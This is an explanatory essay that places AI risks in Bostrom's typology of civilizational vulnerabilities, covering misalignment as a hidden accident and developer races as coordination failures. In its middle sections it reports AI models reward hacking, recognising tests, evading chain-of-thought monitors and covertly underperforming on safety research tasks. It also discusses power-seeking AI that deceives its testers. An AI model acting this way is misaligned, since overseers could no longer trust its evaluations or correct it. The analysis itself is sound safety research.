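# Where AI risks fit in Bostrom's typology of civilizational vulnerabilities

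## The four types of vulnerability and how to tell them apart

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the hypothesis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and sorted the technologies that might confirm it into four types, according to who does the damage and why.

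Some people fear that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will pursue aims nobody gave it, and others that terrorists will use one. Others worry that companies and states will race to build AI too fast, or that many small uses will add up to a large harm. These fears may belong to different types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies. Bostrom says little about AI, so placing it among the four types means working mostly from his definitions.

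### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn, with no way to put them back. Each ball is an idea, a discovery or a technique, and he uses "technology" broadly enough to include ideologies and ways of organizing people as well as machines. A white ball is beneficial. A gray ball does moderate harm, or both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has drawn no black ball so far, more through luck than care. His definition excludes inventions that destroy only other people's societies, as some have helped to do. He suggests that European ocean travel and military reach could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had invented neither.

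Bostrom himself points out that the urn metaphor is too simple. It makes the colour of every ball a complete surprise, whereas researchers often have some idea where a line of work will lead. He suggests imagining that a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour, that elastic bands join some balls so that pulling one out drags others with it, and that a crowd of rival prospectors is reaching in instead of a single careful hand.

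If the hypothesis is true, the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version has two conditions, that technological development continues and that civilization remains in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. A world that stopped inventing, or governed itself quite differently, could survive even if the hypothesis were true.

The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for a world order like the present one, with three features:

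- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states see vital security interests at stake.
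- Motives are diverse. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, for money, power, status or convenience, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

In international relations, "anarchy" usually means that no government stands above the states. Bostrom uses the word to mean this and also that states cannot fully control what individuals do. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders. Societies tolerate this because one murderer can kill only so many people, but they might not if individuals gained vastly greater means of destruction.

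Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression is thought to have cut world GDP by no more than 15 per cent, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. The threshold is still well below human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, which a separate existential-risk version of the hypothesis would require. Bostrom chose it to identify dangers grave enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. For example, people who detest surveillance might still accept a lot of it to prevent the repeated destruction of whole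 regions.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), an essay he wrote with van der Merwe for general readers, takes the same position. The types describe the ways in which a technology could be a black ball, so one can use them without believing that a black ball exists.

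### The four types

In a Type-1 vulnerability, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, acting in the default condition, makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, but Bostrom imagines a world where a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough. The secret would eventually get out, and some of the many people able to build a bomb would want to set one off, out of hatred, for extortion, through delusion or just to see what would happen.

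In this scenario, many bombers together could devastate civilization even if none could do so alone. If N people can build a bomb and a fraction p of them would use it, about pN bombs go off, even without any coordination. Bostrom finds it plausible that no punishment would be enough to deter some small fraction of people, amounting to more than one in a million. At a rate of one in a million, there would be about 8,000 bombers if everyone alive could build a bomb, but only roughly a 1 per cent chance of a single bomber if just 10,000 specialists could.

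The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to make and still count as a civilizational vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make a small bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and Bostrom doubts that this would be a civilizational vulnerability. If the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, that would be a civilizational vulnerability, because only one group would need to succeed.

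A Type-2a vulnerability exists when powerful actors have the ability to devastate civilization and, in the default condition, face incentives to use it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". At the height of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union held some 70,000 nuclear warheads between them, but from about the mid-1960s each could expect to retaliate after an attack, in part because its enemy could not hope to find all its missile submarines. Many strategists believe that this made the standoff stable. Bostrom imagines that submarines were instead easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect, and nuclear weapons were more fragile, so that one explosion would wreck others over a wider area. The side that struck first would then come through almost unharmed, while the other would lose everything. Even if neither government wanted war, each might attack for fear that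 the other, equally afraid, would attack first. Nuclear weapons would be no easier to build in this scenario, but there would be more to gain from using them.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", a world where the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20 °C instead of 3. No driver or power company could cause the disaster alone, but they all have everyday reasons to keep emitting.

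Those reasons can be weak. Bostrom imagines a private act that saves each person who does it some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half of humanity does it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. Type-2b also covers harms other than pollution, such as his example of a mob that keeps growing because it kills anyone who refuses to join.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology that carries a hidden risk and whose discovery leads by default to unintended devastation. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", in which a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and consumes the planet. Bostrom accepts published analyses that put the chance of this at practically zero, but he notes that if it did happen, a flaw in the analysis would be a far more likely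 explanation than bad luck. In their essay, Bostrom and van der Merwe present only the other three types.

### Four questions that separate them

Bostrom supplies definitions and stories, with no checklist. Four questions follow from them and do most of the sorting.

| Question | Type-0 | Type-1 | Type-2a | Type-2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone have to want devastation? | No | Yes | No | No |
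| Would well-coordinated actors still go ahead? | Yes, by mistake | Nearly all would refuse; the residual would not | No | No |
| Can one actor do the damage? | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, or a few can | No, only many together |
| Whom does the incentive move? | Ordinary, responsible actors | Only unusual actors | Ordinary actors with great power | Ordinary actors with little power |

A disaster can be intentional and still belong in Type-2a. A government that launches a first strike means to destroy its enemy, but it acts from a motive that most others would share in its place. The test is whether the disaster depends on someone with values so unusual that he would wreck civilization even if it badly harmed him too. Bostrom points out that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a first strike would choose to do so, a handful of nuclear powers would not be so alarming. In his "easy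 nukes" scenario, the same one in a million is fatal because so many people have the means.

Better coordination would prevent both kinds of Type-2 catastrophe, but not Type-0. If all the important actors could make binding promises and trust one another to keep them, the superpowers would disarm, and the world's drivers and power companies would cut their emissions. The physicists in the strangelets case would still run their experiment, because they and everybody else wrongly believe that its benefits exceed its risks. In practice the distinction blurs a little. Bostrom concedes that even this case may involve some failure of coordination, since the officials who fund particle accelerators may value curiosity more, and safety less, than the public that pays for them, and nations may build accelerators partly for prestige.

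The number of actors distinguishes Type-2a from Type-2b, but it doesn't help identify Type-1, where either a single team with a pathogen or several hundred unconnected bombers can cause the devastation. Type-2a can also involve more than one actor. Bostrom includes in it a case in which several regimes together reach the threshold, each by killing its own people.

Bostrom also notes that one could treat Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1, in which the number of ill-intentioned people needed for a disaster has fallen to zero. A single technology can fall under more than one type, because the typology sorts routes from a technology to devastation. Nuclear physics provides the scenarios for Type-1 and Type-2a, and very nearly provides the one for Type-0.

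### Castle Bravissimo

The most instructive case in Bostrom's paper is a feared accident that does not qualify as Type-0. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project to build an American atomic bomb, realized that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the project's Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first test, in 1945, confirmed this.

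Nine years later American scientists badly miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. They expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would react. The other isotope contributed even more, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Bostrom uses the name "Castle Bravissimo" for an imaginary history in which the scientists were wrong about the atmosphere instead, and the 1945 test ended life on Earth.

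So far this looks like bad luck, and hence Type-0. Bostrom then supposes that the scientists had carefully calculated a 1 per cent chance of ignition and would have needed another ten years of study to settle the matter. The project's leaders would presumably have thought it far better for humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk, so they might have decided that a test was the lesser danger. Bostrom does not claim to know what they would have chosen.

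A little algebra, which is not in his paper, shows what the rival does to the choice. Let D be the loss if the atmosphere ignites, H the harm of a German nuclear monopoly, and q the chance that Germany tests a bomb while the Americans wait. Testing now has an expected cost of 0.01D. Waiting has an expected cost of roughly q(0.01D + H), because a German test would run the same risk of ignition and, if the world survived it, would leave Hitler with the bomb. Testing looks better when

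H > 0.01D × (1 − q)/q

With no rival, q is zero, and the project waits because waiting does no harm in this calculation. At q = 0.5, testing looks better than waiting if a German monopoly would be more than 1 per cent as bad as the end of life on Earth. At q = 0.9, a little over 0.1 per cent is enough. The physics is the same in all three cases. Someone who thinks the end of all life is immeasurably worse than any tyranny would still wait, but for everyone else the pressure to test rises quickly with q.

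This is why Bostrom says the story fits Type-2a. Two governments that could trust each other would both have waited. Rivalry makes the test attractive, and the harm is a risk externality, meaning that one actor keeps the benefit of the risky act while imposing a chance of disaster on everybody else. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that a race to build superintelligent machines could have the same structure. He keeps Type-0 distinct by stipulating that its devastation must come from bad luck and not from a failure to coordinate. Since an accident can fall under either type, telling them apart requires asking what the people responsible would have done without competitors.

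The pressure depends on what each side believes about the other, which may be false. According to Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the possibility of a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and this may have further reduced Hitler's interest in a bomb. If so, Germany was more cautious than its rival believed, and the rival's mistaken fear would have been enough to lead to the test.

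This case may not be a civilizational vulnerability at all, because Bostrom's hypothesis concerns devastation that is extremely likely. A single gamble with a true risk of 1 per cent might be indefensible and still fall far short of a black ball. But the 1 per cent estimate may have been much too low, since the atmosphere does ignite in the story. A long rivalry could also repeat the gamble. At 1 per cent each time, 69 independent gambles bring the chance of disaster to one half, and 230 bring it to 90 per cent.

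### Opening, closing and stabilization

A vulnerability has a beginning and sometimes an end. In the "easy nukes" scenario, it begins when somebody discovers the simple way to make a nuclear bomb. It can end if technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if civilization declines so far that it can no longer produce them. Decline may not be enough, though, because a stockpile can outlast the factories that made it. If no protective technology is possible and no such decline occurs, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

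Stabilization means that the dangerous capability still exists, but the world has left the default condition far enough, and in the right respect, to avoid catastrophe. The change needed depends on the vulnerability. Bostrom looks mainly to preventive policing for Type-1 and to global governance for Type-2a. So even if his hypothesis is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed.

### Four terms from AI

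Applying the same questions to AI requires four more terms. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it more broadly in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as a propensity to act in conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53* that this state law defines the term more precisely, applying it to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes many steps towards a goal, using tools, with little or no human oversight. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give a similar definition in *The 2026 Singapore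 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

Misuse involves someone who intends the harm, whereas misalignment looks like an accident because no one does. Bostrom's Castle Bravissimo example shows that classifying such a case depends heavily on whether the technology's makers would have gone ahead without a rival.

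## The view that misaligned AI is a Type-0 vulnerability

Bostrom does not classify misaligned AI as a Type-0 vulnerability. His footnote on superintelligent machines concerns a race to build them, which he puts under Type-2a. The Type-0 reading comes from applying his definition to other people's arguments about misalignment. It seems obvious at first, because responsible people could build a very capable system for good reasons, and everyone would lose if it turned out to pursue something else. But some parts of the definition fit much better than others.

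### Disaster without malice

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, make the most extreme argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if any company or group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence, an AI more capable than humans, literally everyone will die. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz specifies in *Book Review* that the claim, unlike the title, covers only superintelligence built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques. He agrees with the claim, except that he would put "probably" before "dies".

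Their reasoning starts from how developers make AI. Developers don't write a modern system's aims line by line. They train the system until its behaviour scores well, and they cannot be sure what aims, if any, lie behind the good scores. Prometheus Root's summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's prediction that AIs "will not hate us" but will pursue "weird, strange, alien preferences" to the point of human extinction, killing people because they are in the way. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the authors regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

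The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks a similar worry into six premises about the world by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
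3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

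Carlsmith estimates the chance of each step given the ones before it, then multiplies the estimates together. In 2021 this gave him about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10 per cent. Small changes to the estimates can change the result a lot. For example, six steps with a 60 per cent chance each (not Carlsmith's own figures) multiply to just under 5 per cent, and six with a 70 per cent chance each multiply to almost 12 per cent.

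Misaligned AI differs from an ordinary industrial accident because a capable planner with the wrong objective would have a reason to gain and keep power, which helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or resist cleanup.

Carlsmith has since moved to Anthropic, where he works on the values of its Claude models. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he grants that the argument from alien motives has "real force", but it worries him less than it worries Yudkowsky and Soares, especially for systems of intermediate capability. He thinks alien motives would be a serious problem in a system that pushed extremely hard towards some long-term goal of its own, but that developers do not need to build such a system. They need one that follows instructions safely in the situations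 it will actually meet, and a system with strange motives might do that.

It is difficult to find out in advance whether an AI would cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* distinguishes safe inputs, where a mistake would do little harm, from dangerous inputs, where the AI has a real chance to cause a catastrophe. Developers can watch how an AI behaves on safe inputs, but they have to infer how it would behave on dangerous ones. Their observations don't support that inference if the AI is only pretending to share the developers' aims. Carlsmith thinks there are various ways to prevent such pretence, but that they could easily fail.

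### How much of the definition fits

To count as Type-0, the risk must be hidden, and the devastation must be both inadvertent and the default outcome.

Misaligned AI fits the Type-0 category well in that it doesn't require ill will. Bostrom describes normally responsible people who go ahead after an ordinary amount of scrutiny. Neither Yudkowsky and Soares's story nor Carlsmith's argument requires anyone to want the disaster. It is less clear how to count an AI that resists its makers, since Bostrom had people in mind.

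The scale of the harm fits too. Human extinction far exceeds Bostrom's threshold. Permanent disempowerment might kill nobody, but most people would probably think it bad enough to count.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that disaster is the default outcome is much more contentious. Carlsmith's estimate of 10 per cent is far too low to make disaster the default, although it allows for the possibility that nobody builds the relevant systems by 2070. If there were a 50 per cent chance that people would build and want to deploy them, his figure would imply a 20 per cent risk given that they do, which would be appalling but still well short of "extremely likely". A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.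 Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also complains that the book does not fully explain some of its premises. Anyone who is hopeful about even one of Lawfare's questions has a reason to reject the default claim while still taking the danger seriously.

### How a famous danger could be hidden

People have warned about misaligned AI for decades. In a survey reported by Stanford's AI Index in 2023, 36 per cent of AI researchers agreed at least weakly that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of nuclear war. Developers have voiced concerns too. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reports that OpenAI doubts the industry has solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. If a hidden risk is one that nobody has thought of, misalignment does not qualify.

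But then Bostrom's own strangelet example would also fail, because physicists knew of the general risk and could only have missed a flaw in the analysis that dismissed it. The same goes for the risk of igniting the atmosphere in 1945. The report that Oppenheimer commissioned found it unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but it also said that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was "highly desirable".

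So people can know that a technology is risky in general and still miss a flaw in a particular case. For AI, the flaw would be an unintended aim, or a tendency to seek power, in a system that had passed its developer's tests. One such system would not make AI a Type-0 vulnerability, because Type-0 describes a technology that leads to devastation by default. The methods for building superintelligence would have to produce dangerous flaws that testers usually miss. Carlsmith's third premise is close to this, because it concerns systems that look good enough to deploy but are not.

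The physicists could calculate from established theory, but AI developers have no comparable theory of what aims their training produces. They rely mostly on observing how the system behaves, so their conclusions depend heavily on the quality of their tests.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) raise a different objection in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. They argue that models learn coercion and blackmail, along with cooperation, from the record of human bargaining, and reproduce whatever has worked for people in similar positions. They conclude that alignment failure is "structural, not accidental". A structural failure could still be Type-0, because Bostrom contrasts bad luck with a failure to coordinate, not with regular causes. A strangelet disaster would be Type-0 even though it would follow from the laws of physics. The argument is a stronger objection to the idea that the risk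 is hidden, because it implies that developers could have predicted such behaviour from the training data.

### What testers can see

The harder a fatal flaw is to detect, the less a developer learns when a system passes its tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system has such a flaw, and that sound systems always pass. If the tests catch nine flawed systems in ten, a pass lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If they catch half, it falls to about 5 per cent. If they catch only one in ten, perhaps because flawed systems detect that they are being tested and behave well, it falls only to about 9 per cent.

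Testers do catch some flaws. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* alongside six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Outside testers also find flaws. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes tests by the security company Gray Swan for reward hacking, which means chasing a high score instead of doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

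However, a low rate is hard to interpret if a model can tell when it is being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Its low rate could mean that it rarely cheats, or only that it rarely cheats when it suspects a test. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, similarly reports that nearly every safety measure improved across some 2,300 test sessions, while signs of test recognition rose by about 30 per cent compared with Claude Opus 4.6. The summary attributes the rise more to the wording of refusals than to a change in reasoning, so the increase may overstate the problem.

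Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this has become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, describes a model that behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but is harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. Under adversarial conditions, it could sometimes get past OpenAI's monitors. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that it can do so, but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

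Several OpenAI researchers had anticipated this weakness. They co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The safety experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried more that other companies would copy and extend Astra's design until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

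*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes a later report from OpenAI that Astra met about 10 per cent of hidden grading criteria on coding tasks presented as safety research, against about 16 per cent on matched tasks presented as capabilities work. This result did not depend on telling the model to hide anything. In most of the sessions where researchers had first noticed the problem, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors raised no alarm. Soares took the result as a sign that developers do not know what is going on inside their models. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said that they had no evidence of a strategy, and that the model might find such tasks dubious and be unwilling to refuse openly. Whatever the explanation, people found the flaw during real work and then built a test that confirmed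 it.

In its pilot risk report (2025), Anthropic called the overall risk of this kind from Claude Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible". In 2026, it called the risk from Claude Opus 4.8 "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.8*). It found no new concerning alignment properties in the later Claude Opus 5 (*System Card*, 2026).

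How reassuring such a verdict is depends on the argument behind it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 relies partly on the claim that the model could not undermine its own assessment, in part because it was unreliable at complex tasks. That reason weakens as models become more capable. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly argues that the card is in places more reassuring than the evidence warrants, given the model's recognition of tests and the use of AI models as judges, though it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

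None of this evidence shows a tested model concealing a catastrophic aim, but it does show that tests and monitors can miss things, and that some of them are getting weaker while measured behaviour improves. The most pessimistic theory is hard to refute because a flaw that stayed invisible until it was fatal would produce the same good results as no flaw. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who work on AI themselves, make this objection in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). It is a fair objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence, but it has less force against the modest claim that testers may overlook something important, since testers have already done so.

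### Could safety work make the failure worse?

Bostrom treats scrutiny as either finding the danger or missing it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work could also increase the harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip enough to take her higher but not enough to prevent the fall. Without the chalk she will break a few bones, but the higher fall could kill her, so a decent bystander should refuse.

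Their argument about AI has four premises: a safety failure is certain to happen at some point; the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be; safety measures raise the expected level of power at the first failure; and one should not do what one expects to make things worse. They conclude that one should not provide safety measures. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, about 120,000 times fewer than Bostrom's threshold. Civilization would survive a failure of that size, terrible as it would be. They fear that safety work removes early failures like this and leaves a later one that civilization does not survive. If they are right, responsible developers could bring about a Type-0 disaster partly by being careful.

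The certainty of failure is open to doubt. Suppose the risk of failure starts at a rate of h a year and then shrinks at a steady rate r as safety improves. The chance that a failure ever happens is

1 − e^(−h/r)

With h at 10 per cent, the chance that the failure ever happens is 86 per cent if the risk shrinks at 5 per cent a year, but 18 per cent if it shrinks at 50 per cent a year. Fast enough progress on safety can therefore prevent the failure, not just postpone it.

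Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so fast. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires ever greater precision, whereas great power can do damage without any. If developers use AI to improve safety, its power to protect may keep up with its power to harm on average, but even a brief lapse could be disastrous. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, so risk rises while the lack of a disaster reassures people. If the yearly risk can never fall below some minimum, failure does become certain in the long run, but it could take a very long time. If the risk stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, the average wait would be 1,000 years, and a great many people would live good lives in the meantime.

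The paper acknowledges in a footnote that later failures are worse only until failure becomes fatal. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the first failure of a superintelligence would kill everyone, so postponing it would gain years without making the outcome worse. The argument applies best to earlier, weaker systems, whose failures people could survive and learn from.

It also matters whether an early failure would prevent larger ones later. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but it is clearly right because the town and the city are doomed either way. That reasoning fails if losing the village would lead the town to protect itself. Early AI failures are worth having only if they would make developers stop or change course, and nobody knows how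 likely that is. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such cases need careful study, and add that systems that seem safe may attract more funding and so bring the disaster sooner.

Chalk is also a poor analogy for much safety work. It helps the climber keep going, but a test that exposes a hidden flaw can give her a reason to come down, an option the example excludes. The argument is strongest against measures that suppress visible misbehaviour and leave its cause in place, and much weaker against better ways of finding out what a model is doing.

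### Whether coordinated developers would go ahead

A Type-0 vulnerability also requires that well-coordinated actors would go ahead with the dangerous technology by mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not fit this condition well. If everyone accepted it, coordinated developers would not build superintelligence, and any disaster would come from a failure to coordinate. The danger they describe is Type-0 only if the people in charge consider the warning and sincerely reject it.

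Carlsmith lists deception and competition among the factors that could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI system. If the system deceived its testers, even a cautious developer with no rivals could release it in good faith, which would be a Type-0 vulnerability. If developers saw the warning signs but released it anyway for fear of a rival, that would be Bostrom's Type-2a, though a single release could involve both types.

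OpenAI's disclosures about Astra make hidden flaws more plausible, but they also make ignorance a weaker excuse. The physicists in the strangelet story have no particular reason to doubt the analysis they trust, whereas a developer that has measured a decline in its own monitoring knows that a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. If coordinated developers who knew this would wait for better tests, Type-0 covers only the flaws that those tests would also miss.

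## The view that the race to build AI is a Type-2a vulnerability

A developer might prefer to wait for better tests but go ahead anyway because it expects somebody else not to wait. Bostrom suggests in note 29 of his paper that a race to develop superintelligence could be a real-world Type-2a vulnerability. In unfavourable circumstances, the leading developer would have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. This note is the paper's most direct statement about where AI fits in the typology.

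Even a leader that cares only about avoiding disaster may have reason to launch. Suppose, for illustration, that it puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent if it launches now and at 30 per cent if its rival launches instead. It should then launch if it thinks the rival is more than one-third likely to go ahead. The rival can reason in the same way, and each may believe that the other is the reckless one.

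### Why a chance of disaster is enough

Bostrom's definition of Type-2a requires powerful actors to have the ability to devastate civilization and incentives to use it. No AI developer has an incentive to cause such devastation, but Bostrom accepts that the harm can be probabilistic, as in his Castle Bravissimo story. Developers do have an incentive to launch AI systems, and launching them could devastate civilization.

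The danger is mostly a risk externality. The developer's own staff would suffer in a disaster too, but they are a tiny fraction of the people exposed, so a company that weighs only its own gains and losses leaves out nearly all of the harm.

As with Castle Bravissimo, one small gamble would not be enough to make the race a civilizational vulnerability. Bostrom doesn't say in his note how large the risk would be, but he cites a model, which he helped build, of how competition might raise it.

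### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be powerful enough to transform the world. The model has few parts:

- Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. If µ is large, skill matters much more than willingness to take risks.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
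- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins. At e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

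The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The authors thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Suppose a team in this position lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth s × e, so the team gains about εse/µ. However, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the chance of disaster is now higher by ε, which costs it ε/n. The temptation to cut corners disappears when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

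s = µ/(en)

as long as this is less than 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en).

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Because both reduce safety equally, the more capable team wins, just as it would if both were completely safe, but each team's expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Both would sign a binding agreement to be careful, so the disaster comes from a failure to coordinate, as Type-2a requires.

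The table applies the paper's formulas, with µ = 1, to the numbers of teams and levels of enmity in the paper's graphs.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

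At either level of enmity, going from two teams to five makes the race more dangerous in every column. A team with many rivals is unlikely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and with many competitors the winner is rarely weak. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

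The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that learns it is weak will cut corners to make up for it. If all the capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a close rival is therefore less careful than one with a comfortable lead. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability, depends on the enmity and on how much skill matters.

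These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry and the model ends the race at the first launch. The model also gives safety no commercial value, although customers may well avoid a product that misbehaves. It does show that competition alone can lead developers making sensible choices to create a very high risk, even when none of them is malicious or mistaken about the danger.

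### What later models change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for less decisive races, in which a small lead only improves a state's chances. They find that less decisive races are usually safer, and that public information about capabilities is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. States that discover they are far apart compete less, which can outweigh the extra danger when they discover they are close. The earlier warning about information therefore depends partly on how decisive the race is.

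Real developers can also wait and learn, unlike the teams in the 2013 model. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states deciding when to deploy a technology as they gradually come to understand it. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds off unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the lagging state is only slightly behind, it may cut corners to gamble on winning. In that case the shared risk falls if it catches up, so a neck-and-neck race is not always the most dangerous kind.

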